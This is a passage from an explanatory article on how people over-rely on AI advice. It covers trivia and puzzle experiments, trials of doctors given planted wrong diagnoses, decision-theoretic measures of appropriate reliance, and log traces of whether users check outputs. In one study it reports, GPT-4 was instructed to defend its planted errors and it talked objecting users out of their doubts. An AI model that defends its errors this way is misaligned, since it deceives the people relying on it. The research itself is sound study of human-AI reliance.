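Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. Experiment 4 is the most informative because participants didn't choose whether to see the advice. Without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%, while "I don't know" answers fell by about 34 points and right answers by about 20. The advice therefore led some people away from answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

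Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 without payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it. People were less willing to say "I don't know" in this experiment than in the others, even without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess.

The scoring may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota Aygo, but the answer key also accepted "a car". For the turtle question, it accepted green, brown or blue. A vague guess could therefore earn a point, while someone who copied the model's more specific "Fiat 500" apparently earned none. But the scoring can't explain why "I don't know" answers almost disappeared.

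### What payment and time limits change

In an online experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. When this group consulted the chat and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). They thus became more selective about which advice to follow, whereas the warnings and highlights that Bo and colleagues tested mostly did not have this effect.

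But the wrong advice seems to have done as much damage as before. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chat as a baseline.

| Group | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | −11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | −18.7 points |

The gap between the two differences could easily be chance, because the baseline is a single puzzle per person, but nothing suggests that payment and feedback reduced the harm. People who tried harder got more puzzles right on their own, so wrong advice could turn more of their right answers into wrong ones. An operator who tracked only how often users rejected wrong advice would see a large improvement, even though the harm may not have fallen.

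The experiment also does not show whether the money or the feedback made people more selective. Participants would have learned from the feedback within a few puzzles that the assistant was often wrong, but users of an ordinary service rarely find that out so quickly.

Marcoccia and colleagues offered participants money but no feedback. When people had access to the AI, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. Among participants who could choose whether to see advice, payment also reduced how often they asked for it, from 5.44 to 4.93 of six questions in experiment 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in experiment 3. Payment didn't significantly increase the share of "I don't know" answers in experiment 2, which mentioned the payment only at the start. In experiments 3 and 4, which repeated the payment rule with every question, that share rose by about 6 percentage points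 among people with AI.

They still answered far too often. Under the payment rule in experiment 4, the average participant with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents without AI. Anyone who said "I don't know" six times would lose nothing. Effort may also help less with these questions than with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because a person can work out the price of a ball by thinking harder but can't work out what Monica drives that way.

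Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In another experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. Among participants who opened the chat, those with a time limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, and those without one followed it 74.6% of the time. The limit did make people worse at the puzzles. On the one they attempted without AI, their success rate was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people without a limit.

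### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Experiments with puzzles and film trivia may not show how people behave in their own field. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in a 2025 randomized trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For 22 of the doctors the recommendations were unaltered, while the other 22 saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

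Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Scores averaged 84.9% for doctors offered unaltered advice and 73.3% for those offered advice with the planted errors. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. This doesn't bias the comparison, which includes all participants whether or not they looked at the advice.

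Only half the cases contained errors, so the averages understate the errors' effect on those cases. If the errors affected no other cases, the doctors' first-choice accuracy fell by about 29 points where the advice was wrong. They would have missed roughly a third of the diagnoses they could otherwise have got right, which is serious but well below four in five.

The trial shows that doctors made worse diagnoses with wrong advice from ChatGPT than with right advice. It can't show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT, because neither group worked without AI. The gap between the groups therefore includes both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice, in unknown proportions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the same gap was about 40 points, of which 25 were help and 14 were harm.

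A second trial, also with planted errors, tested a remedy for over-trust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were wrong. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

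Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues may have prompted closer scrutiny, but the traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion on each case, so they could have improved by trusting the light without examining the diagnosis more carefully.

Errors planted by researchers also may not resemble the ones a model makes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that the AI made by itself. 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, saw an answer and citations from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

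The physicians were right and the AI was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. They kept their answer in 64.6% of those cases. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have judged the citation more favorably. But if apparent evidence has even half this effect, an experimenter can raise or lower the acceptance rate by choosing how convincing to make the planted error.

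Professional experience reduces over-trust but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

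### Why 80% is not a rate for daily life

A figure such as "80% follow wrong answers" measures how often people accept an error when they meet one, not how much of what they accept from AI is wrong. That second share also depends on how often the AI errs, and these experiments contain far more errors than ordinary use. If an assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers and people accept 80% of those errors, they adopt 16 wrong answers in every 1,000. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, where half the advice was wrong, the same acceptance rate would produce 400 in every 1,000.

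Even the figure of 16 is right only if people would accept the same share of errors when errors are rare. They might accept a larger share, because an assistant that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert, or a smaller one, because everyday errors are often easier to notice. A programmer finds out when the code doesn't run, and a person asking about her own street may spot a mistake immediately. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would decline as much if the AI were usually right.

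The questions were unusual too. Shaw and Nave chose puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and had the AI give it. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that participants were unlikely to know and that Step 3.5 Flash would get wrong. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but frequently got the others right. An acceptance rate for one set of errors can't show whether the errors that remain in newer models are harder for users to catch than a wrong turtle colour, or whether they are on subjects that fewer people ask about.

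Participants also had little to lose. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments they could lose at most 60 cents, in Shaw and Nave's they could only miss a small bonus, and the patients in Qazi's first trial were fictitious. Shaw and Nave's 80% fell to 58% when people earned small sums and got feedback, so the rate varies even for the same puzzles. Larger stakes might lower it further, but results from a 20-cent reward can't show by how much. Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use outside aids. People can look things up at work or at home, and an experiment that forbids this can't measure how often they would.

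The AI's advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. The researchers argue that this error rate rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Yet someone who had often received correct answers from chatbots might reasonably have expected this one to answer questions about a film better than she could. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever she thought the answer more likely right than wrong. Relying on the AI would still have lost her money, but whether she made an error of judgement depends on what she could have known about the AI before she accepted its answer.

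## When is it reasonable to follow the AI?

Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When she is unsure, she should follow the AI. If the AI is wrong that time, her over-reliance rate goes up, even though rejecting the answer would have been foolish.

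Fok and Weld use the name "outcome-graded reliance" for any standard that depends only on whether the AI's answer was right. They object that nobody can apply such a standard until the outcome is known, so consulting the best doctor in the world becomes a mistake if the patient is unlucky. They also object that it can lead to opposite verdicts on identical choices. Suppose two loan applications contain the same details, and a bank officer follows the AI's advice to approve both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the officer relied on the AI appropriately for the first loan and over-relied on it for the second.

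Their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, means following the AI when it is expected to do better than the person, and not otherwise. Researchers still usually judge reliance by outcomes. In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance as adopting advice only when it is correct, or being able to tell correct advice from incorrect.

### The clerk and an ideal decision-maker

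*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a calculation. It starts from a contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too rarely. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too often.

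The same puzzle arises with the housing clerk, who seems to rely on the AI both too little and too much. She got 75.5% of her 200 notices right, but would have got 80% right by following the AI every time. Yet she also adopted 28 of its 40 wrong answers, and these account for more than half of her 49 mistakes.

To resolve this, Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and must adopt one of the two answers. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each is to be right, given everything she can see. The comparison uses four quantities:

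- The **reliance level** is the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The clerk did this in 67 of 100 disagreements, so her level is 0.67, the same as her switch fraction.
- The **rational baseline** is the best score available to someone who must choose either the person or the AI and stick with that choice for every case. For the clerk, that means copying the AI every time, so the baseline is 0.80.
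- The **rational benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's score when she chooses case by case. Suppose the details of a notice always reveal which answer is right. She then gets everything right except the ten shared mistakes, and scores 0.95.
- The **value of complementation** is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 0.15. It is the most that choosing between the two answers can add to the better of them.

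In the 100 disagreements, the ideal decision-maker chooses the AI's answer 70 times, so the ideal reliance level is 0.70. Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as a level above the ideal and under-reliance as a level below it, so the clerk under-relies slightly.

Her reliance level therefore can't explain most of the gap between 0.755 and 0.95. To find out what does, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best occasions. With 67 chances to follow the AI, she uses all of them on notices it got right. She keeps the clerk's answer on the other 33, of which 30 are right. Adding the 90 notices that both got right gives 187, or 0.935. Two kinds of loss follow from this figure:

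reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) ÷ value of complementation = (0.95 − 0.935) ÷ 0.15 = 0.10

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − actual score) ÷ value of complementation = (0.935 − 0.755) ÷ 0.15 = 1.20

The losses add up to 1.30, more than the whole gain available, because the clerk finished below the baseline. She lost 1.5 percentage points by following the AI the wrong number of times and 18 points by following it on the wrong notices. On those notices, she accepted 18 of the AI's wrong answers in place of her own right ones and turned down 21 of its right answers.

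The clerk can barely tell which of the AI's answers are right. Until she learns to, she would gain 4.5 points by following the AI every time instead of about two times in three, as she does now. A level of 0.70 is ideal only for someone who can tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### How much could she have known?

The benchmark of 0.95 optimistically assumes that the details of a notice are always enough to determine the right answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, argues that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for the limited information people have when they decide. Fok and Weld likewise ask what information the expectation should be based on and give several possibilities.

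A person who knows only her own track record and the AI's should always defer to whichever is better, and can never beat it. She can do better if she also looks at the individual case. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. It also helps to know what kinds of errors the AI makes. If it almost never gives a false positive, a person can accept its positive answers and focus on checking the negative ones. Fok and Weld doubt that the AI's explanations add much, unless they let the person verify the answer.

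The diagnosis of the clerk depends on what information the ideal decision-maker has. Suppose the law on notice periods has just changed, and 20 of the 100 disagreements involve the new rule. The clerk is right in 16 of those, while the AI is right in 66 of the other 80. If the ideal decision-maker can tell from the details only whether the new rule applies, she follows the clerk on those 20 notices and the AI on the rest. If she can tell nothing from them about who is right, she follows the AI every time. The clerk's own answers are the same throughout the table.

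| What the details reveal | Ideal reliance level | Benchmark | Lost through following the AI too seldom | Lost through following it on the wrong notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right | 0.70 | 95.0% | 1.5 points | 18.0 points |
| Whether the new rule applies | 0.80 | 86.0% | 4.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 80.0% | 6.6 points | −2.1 points |

With full information, nearly all of the clerk's loss comes from poor discrimination, while with no information, all of it comes from following the AI too seldom. The negative figure in the last row means she did slightly better than someone who followed the AI in 67 randomly chosen disagreements. She got 151 answers right, and that person would get about 147 on average. Random choice would do at least as well as she did about one time in four, so her record is weak evidence that she can tell good advice from bad. Her employer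 should check that the notices contain clues she could learn to use before sending her on a course to improve her discrimination.

Guo and colleagues face this problem whenever every case is different, as with text documents, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. They estimate the benchmark in two ways. For the high estimate, they treat the experiment's data as the complete truth, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the hindsight that Fok and Weld object to, since it knows how each case turned out. For the low estimate, they group similar cases, work out whom to follow in each group, and test the result on held-out data. A wide gap between the two estimates would be a sign that the diagnosis depends on the assumption, as it does for the clerk.

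### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. They used the high estimate for the main results and reported that the low estimate supported the same conclusions.

In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The original analysis found that people performed better when they got more help from the AI, but the reanalysis found that they would nearly always have done better still by copying its answers. Even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from seeing the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI, however much help they received. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper, makes the general point that a better score on a standard test shows that the AI's answers are worth more alone, whereas an assistant's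 value depends on what its answers are worth combined with the person's knowledge.

The reanalysis also explained why people who saw the AI's accuracy did better on the hotel task than people who saw a heatmap explaining its answer. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment using law school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve the results. The researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Accepting its answers on the wrong questions lowered it far more. To reduce that larger loss, designers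 need to give people information about when the AI is likely to fail, because lowering their general trust in it would address only the smaller one.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount people relied on the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to rely on it.

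### How reliance limits accuracy

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues work out what accuracy is possible when someone accepts a given share of an AI's answers. They consider yes/no questions where the person sees the AI's advice from the start, so their analysis doesn't require the person to answer first without it.

Suppose an AI is right on seven questions out of ten, and someone accepts seven of its answers. If she overrides exactly the three wrong ones, she gets everything right. If she accepts all three wrong answers and overrides three right ones, she gets four out of ten. The same acceptance rate can therefore lead to a score as low as 40% or as high as 100%.

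Rejecting too many answers does damage that no amount of skill can repair. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes ten mistakes in 100 answers. Someone who overrides more than 20 of the 100 must override more right answers than wrong ones, so she will finish below 90% however well she chooses. In general, a person can beat the AI only if she accepts more than this share of its answers:

minimum acceptance = 2 × AI accuracy − 100%

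The minimum acceptance rate is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. There is no maximum, because someone who overrides only one answer in 100 can still improve on the AI if that answer is wrong. As systems become more accurate, people can override fewer answers and still improve on them.

For the clerk's AI, the minimum is 60%. Her final answers match the AI's 83.5% of the time, so her accuracy could be anywhere from 63.5% to 96.5%. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting a larger share of answers than the AI gets right, so she over-relies by their standard (83.5% against 80%), but she under-relies by Guo and colleagues' standard (0.67 against 0.70). The two standards disagree because of the ten notices that she and the AI both got wrong. A perfect score would require her to reject the AI's answer on those ten, but Guo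 and colleagues' ideal decision-maker can't get them right because it can only choose between her answer and the AI's.

This also means the benchmark isn't quite the upper limit Guo and colleagues take it to be. A clerk who went back to the statute might correct a few of the shared mistakes and score above 0.95. A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), drops the restriction and lets the ideal decision-maker give any answer the information supports.

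Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, from 0 for the worst result possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. They say researchers can use it to compare studies because the AI's accuracy doesn't influence it, but their formula includes that accuracy. When someone accepts more answers than the AI gets right, the score is the share of their overrides that were correct. Twelve of the clerk's 33 overrides were correct, so she scores 0.36. Overriding at random would score 0.20 with her AI and 0.10 with one that was right 90% of the time, so a score of 0.36 represents more skill with the better AI.

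People can reach the same accuracy while relying on an AI to very different degrees. In one hypothetical example, the AI is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first kind, people accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them right, while with the second they accept 90%, and the answers they reject are all right. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would call the two explanations equally effective.

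People can also outperform an AI by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten answers, someone who can't tell right advice from wrong and accepts seven answers at random will still beat it 18.3% of the time. If the AI is right on 60% of 100 answers, the same person accepting 95 at random has about a 31% chance of beating it. A study in which a person and an AI together narrowly outperform the AI may therefore show only heavy reliance and a few lucky overrides.

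When Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments, some participants seemed to be choosing almost at random. In a study by Liu and colleagues, people accepted 86% to 88% of the answers from an AI that was right about 67% of the time, and their final accuracy was about 61%. In an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice accepted closer to the ideal share of it but were less accurate. This resembles the pattern in the re-arrest study and suggests that answering first does not necessarily improve decisions, even when it reduces reliance.

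Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell exactly when the AI is right. They follow it then and otherwise use their own judgment. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Their reliance is equally good, but Blake makes many more mistakes. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should either judge reliance by strategy or stop using the term "appropriate reliance", and that overall performance is a better goal for a system.

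### What the rational standard requires

Guo and colleagues need the person's own answer for their calculation, and they assume that she has formed one and has also considered the AI's. If she pastes in the AI's answer without thinking about the question, or never reads it, her reliance level doesn't describe a choice between two answers. Schoeffer and colleagues don't need a first answer, but they still need to know which of the AI's answers were right.

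Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. In one example from the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues score the decision to carry an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one loses 100 points, and carrying one on a dry day loses 50. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home loses 40 points on average and taking it loses 30, so taking it is the right decision even though it probably won't rain.

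Whether the clerk should follow the AI on her 200 notices also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that telling a tenant an invalid notice is valid is five times as bad as the opposite mistake, because the tenant could lose her home. When the AI calls a notice valid and the clerk disagrees, the clerk should follow it only if it is right more than five times in six. If it is right in 70% of such disagreements, she should keep her own answer every time, even though following the AI would make her more accurate. A landlord might well disagree that one mistake is five times as bad as the other. When people can't agree on the ratio, they can use the 2025 paper's method to repeat the calculation across a family of scoring rules and find the worst-case limit on performance.

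Participants also need to know the costs and have some idea of how often the AI is right. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can't attribute poor results to biased judgement unless it gave people enough information to work out the best choice. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had provided that information in at least one version of the experiment.

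Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz has the same shortcoming, because even participants who knew the payoffs didn't know how often the AI was wrong. People who use AI services rarely know this either, and what they learned about one model may not hold for its replacement.

Reliance is even harder to measure when answers are open-ended. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks where people can settle on an answer between their own and the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the practice of scoring reliance as acceptance or rejection to studies of AI systems that predict a single label. When someone keeps only part of a reply, their level of reliance is unclear.

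Advice can also change what people look up. *Does AI Help or Harm?*, a 2026 theoretical paper, models a decision-maker who sees the AI's advice and then chooses what further information to pay for before acting. The advice may improve her decision or make it worse, partly because of what she chooses to look up afterwards. For example, the clerk may not open the statute when the AI agrees with her. Whether she should have opened it depends partly on how much time that would have taken. Guo and colleagues' two losses measure only how often she ended up with the better answer, not whether she opened the statute.

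## How can one tell whether a person checked?

The clerk's letters don't show whether she opened the statute, because when the assistant's answer is right, she writes the same letter whether she checked it or not. Suppose she asks the assistant 500 questions and it is right 95% of the time. She checks 100 randomly chosen answers and catches every error among them. She uses the other 400 as they are.

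| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 95 | 5 |
| Not checked | 380 | 20 |

A count of accepted errors would come to 20 and leave out the 380 right answers that she also used unchecked. If the office switches to a model that is right 99% of the time and her habits don't change, she will still use 400 answers unchecked, but only about four of them will be wrong. Her employer may credit last month's training course with the drop in errors. The share of wrong answers she accepts would correctly stay at 80%, but it would be calculated from five wrong answers instead of 25.

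A measure of checking can use all 500 answers, but it requires a record of what the clerk looked at, which is easier to keep in a simulator than during real work.

### Operators who had to click to see

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, recorded how much information people looked at before they accepted a machine's diagnosis. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that named the cause of each fault. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Participants checked less than they needed to, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Seeing the aid fail during training made people check more.

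The same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, reported a companion experiment with 23 engineering students. The students could look up tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds. Every look therefore left a record. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm it, and then calculated a score:

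verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ relevant readings needed

Scores range from 0, for accepting a diagnosis without opening anything, to 1, for opening everything relevant. The students averaged 0.60 over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, even though the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. This result fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions can't prevent automation bias.

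At the fourteenth fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the repair it recommended. Over the first nine faults, these students had averaged 0.49, while those who caught the error had averaged 0.89. The difference between the groups was therefore measurable while the aid was still right. Only six students caught the error, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

The experiment also showed that people can be careful about one function of a machine and careless about another. Half the students had trained with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm. During quiet periods they looked at the readings more often than the others (19 clicks a minute against 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. A single score for how much someone checks "the AI" would hide this difference. A lawyer who once received an invented case from a chat assistant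 may look up every citation afterwards and still never check the assistant's arithmetic.

About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Two years later, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, studied how this happens. They gave 88 engineering students a similar simulation and stopped it as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Then they asked which readings the student had opened and what the readings had shown.

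| What the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the relevant readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not recall correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, recalled them correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Skitka's two explanations for such errors are not looking and discounting the evidence. The first accounts for six of the 11 students who were misled, and the second for one. The other four seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. But the questions came after the decision, so some may have read the gauge properly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error couldn't recall all the readings. A measure based on clicks alone would have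 counted five of the 11 misled students as having checked perfectly.

Reichenbach and colleagues also measured trust, and it changed differently from checking. In one group, the aid failed at the start of the session. These students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking didn't decline as their trust returned, and they went on opening 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. From the trust ratings alone, someone might have concluded that the students who saw the failure were becoming careless.

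### The traces an assistant leaves

In the simulator, all the evidence was on one screen, and the researchers could say which readings each diagnosis required. People using a chat assistant can find evidence anywhere, and for most questions nobody can list in advance what they should consult. The assistant's operator therefore has only partial traces of checking, and each trace can suggest a check that never happened or fail to show one that did.

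| Trace | What it detects | How it can suggest a check that didn't happen | How it can miss a real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited source | The user loaded the page | She closes it without reading, or reads the wrong part | She knows the source already or has it in print |
| Running tests on code | The code passed or failed | The assistant wrote the tests and built the same mistake into them | She reads the code line by line |
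| Searching elsewhere | She looked for something outside the chat | She was searching for something else, or the result repeats the same error | She searches on her phone or asks a colleague |
| Editing before use | She changed the text | She changes only the tone | She checks everything and finds nothing to change |
| Challenging the reply | She had a doubt | The same model defends its own answer | She takes her doubt elsewhere |
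| Time before acceptance | How long she waited | She answers the telephone | She recognizes the answer at once |
| Eye movements | Where she looked on the screen | She looks without taking anything in | She compares the answer with what she remembers |

Prior knowledge makes all of these traces harder to interpret. If the clerk has applied a section of the statute every week for ten years, she can compare the assistant's answer with her memory of the section. This is an independent check, because her memory doesn't come from the assistant, but it takes a second and appears in no log. A trainee who knows nothing about the section and accepts the answer at once would leave the same record. Traces therefore tend to make experts look more careless than they are.

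Most services already record how long people take, but time can fail to show a difference in checking. Reichenbach and colleagues compared students who had seen the aid fail with students who hadn't, and found that the groups differed in how many readings they opened but not significantly in how long they took. Very short times are more informative than long ones. Someone who pastes a 600-word reply into a letter four seconds after the first word appears hasn't read it, but someone who pastes it ten minutes later may have spent the time checking the statute or doing something unrelated.

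Tests are among the best checks when a person or organization wrote them independently of the assistant. They are less useful when the assistant writes both the code and the tests, because a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Many coding assistants also run tests on their own, so a log may contain hundreds of test runs whose results the user never looked at. An operator would need to record who started each test, who wrote it, and whether the user saw the result.

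Editing has the opposite weakness from most traces, because a thorough check may leave no edit. If the assistant drafts a correct letter, a clerk who compares every line with the statute will send it unchanged. Editing is therefore a poor measure of checking when the assistant is usually right, which is when a process measure would be most useful.

### Five patterns in the logs of 77 people

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* tests whether traces like these are associated with over-reliance on a chat assistant. The 77 participants came from two universities and had an average age of 22. They worked on their own computers, with the task on one half of the screen and a GPT-4 chat on the other. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions, switches between tabs, and any pause of more than three seconds.

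Each participant did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt, and the researchers had planted errors in the assistant's answers.

| Task | Planted errors | Evidence participants could use | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for surviving on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | Common sense | How much worse they did with the assistant than without it |
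| Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | The article | Share of the 11 errors in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as prices and locations | Web search | Share of the 20 errors in the plan |

The researchers instructed the model to stand by its errors and justify them if anyone objected.

To find patterns, they cut the logs into overlapping stretches of between 10 and 60 seconds, starting a new one every second. A neural network compressed each stretch into a short list of numbers, and an algorithm grouped the stretches that resembled one another. This produced 154 groups. The researchers kept 54 in which over-reliance scores were similar in the data used to form the group and in data they had held back. In 18 of those, the scores were significantly high or low. They then read typical stretches from these groups, compared them with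 participants' own descriptions of their strategies, and identified five patterns:

- Copying and pasting, in the trip task. People with high over-reliance pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit them. People with low over-reliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards.
- Reading the task first, in the summary and trip tasks. People with low over-reliance scrolled through the task page near the start, typically within the first half-minute. This never appeared in a high-scoring group.
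- Returning to the assistant, in the survival task. People with high over-reliance switched between the chat and the task three or four times in ten seconds, looking at the chat before placing each item. The others read the reply and then ranked the items on their own.
- Rough or precise editing, in the summary task. People with high over-reliance scrolled quickly to obvious places, such as the top of a text box, and copied or pasted long passages. The others clicked on particular words and changed them.
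- Hesitating and then asking the assistant again, in the survival task. Nine people paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat. This appeared only in high-scoring groups.

The last pattern matters most for measuring checks, because a challenge looks like scrutiny in a log. One participant in this group asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good objection to the assistant's claim that matches are vital there. But these participants raised their objections with the assistant itself, and it persuaded them. One wrote of discussing the disagreement with GPT "and it convinced me". The model had been instructed not to admit its mistakes when challenged, so a model that did admit them might have produced a different result.

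The remaining patterns describe how people handled the assistant's text, and they are little evidence of whether anyone compared it with other sources. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs also pastes the errors in them, so the scoring method almost guarantees a link between heavy pasting and retained errors. Anyone who copies a ranking one item at a time has to keep looking back at it, whether or not they check it. Participants could search the web only in the trip task, and none of the five patterns describes searching.

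A low score can mean that a participant used the assistant sparingly rather than checked its output. In the summary and trip tasks, the researchers divided the number of errors a participant kept by the total number they had planted, including any that the participant never saw. Someone who took only two attractions from the assistant and chose the rest herself would keep few of the 20 errors, even if she checked nothing.

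Each stretch of the log also received the person's score for the whole task, so if someone worked carefully for ten seconds but later pasted in every error, those ten seconds were still treated as typical of high over-reliance. Part of the test for keeping a group was that its scores in the original and held-back data didn't differ significantly. Small groups can pass this test because they contain too little data to reveal a difference.

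It's also unclear how far the patterns apply outside the experiment. Most participants were of student age. The researchers told everyone to use the assistant, set tasks that were hard to finish without it in 15 minutes, and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who didn't take part seriously. They acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same traces. They suggest that a service could respond to the patterns, for example by highlighting names and numbers when a user pastes repeatedly, but they didn't test this. They also say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They found only correlations, so an operator who used the patterns as a working detector would be going well beyond the evidence.

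### Calculating a verification rate

An operator with usable traces can summarize them in one figure:
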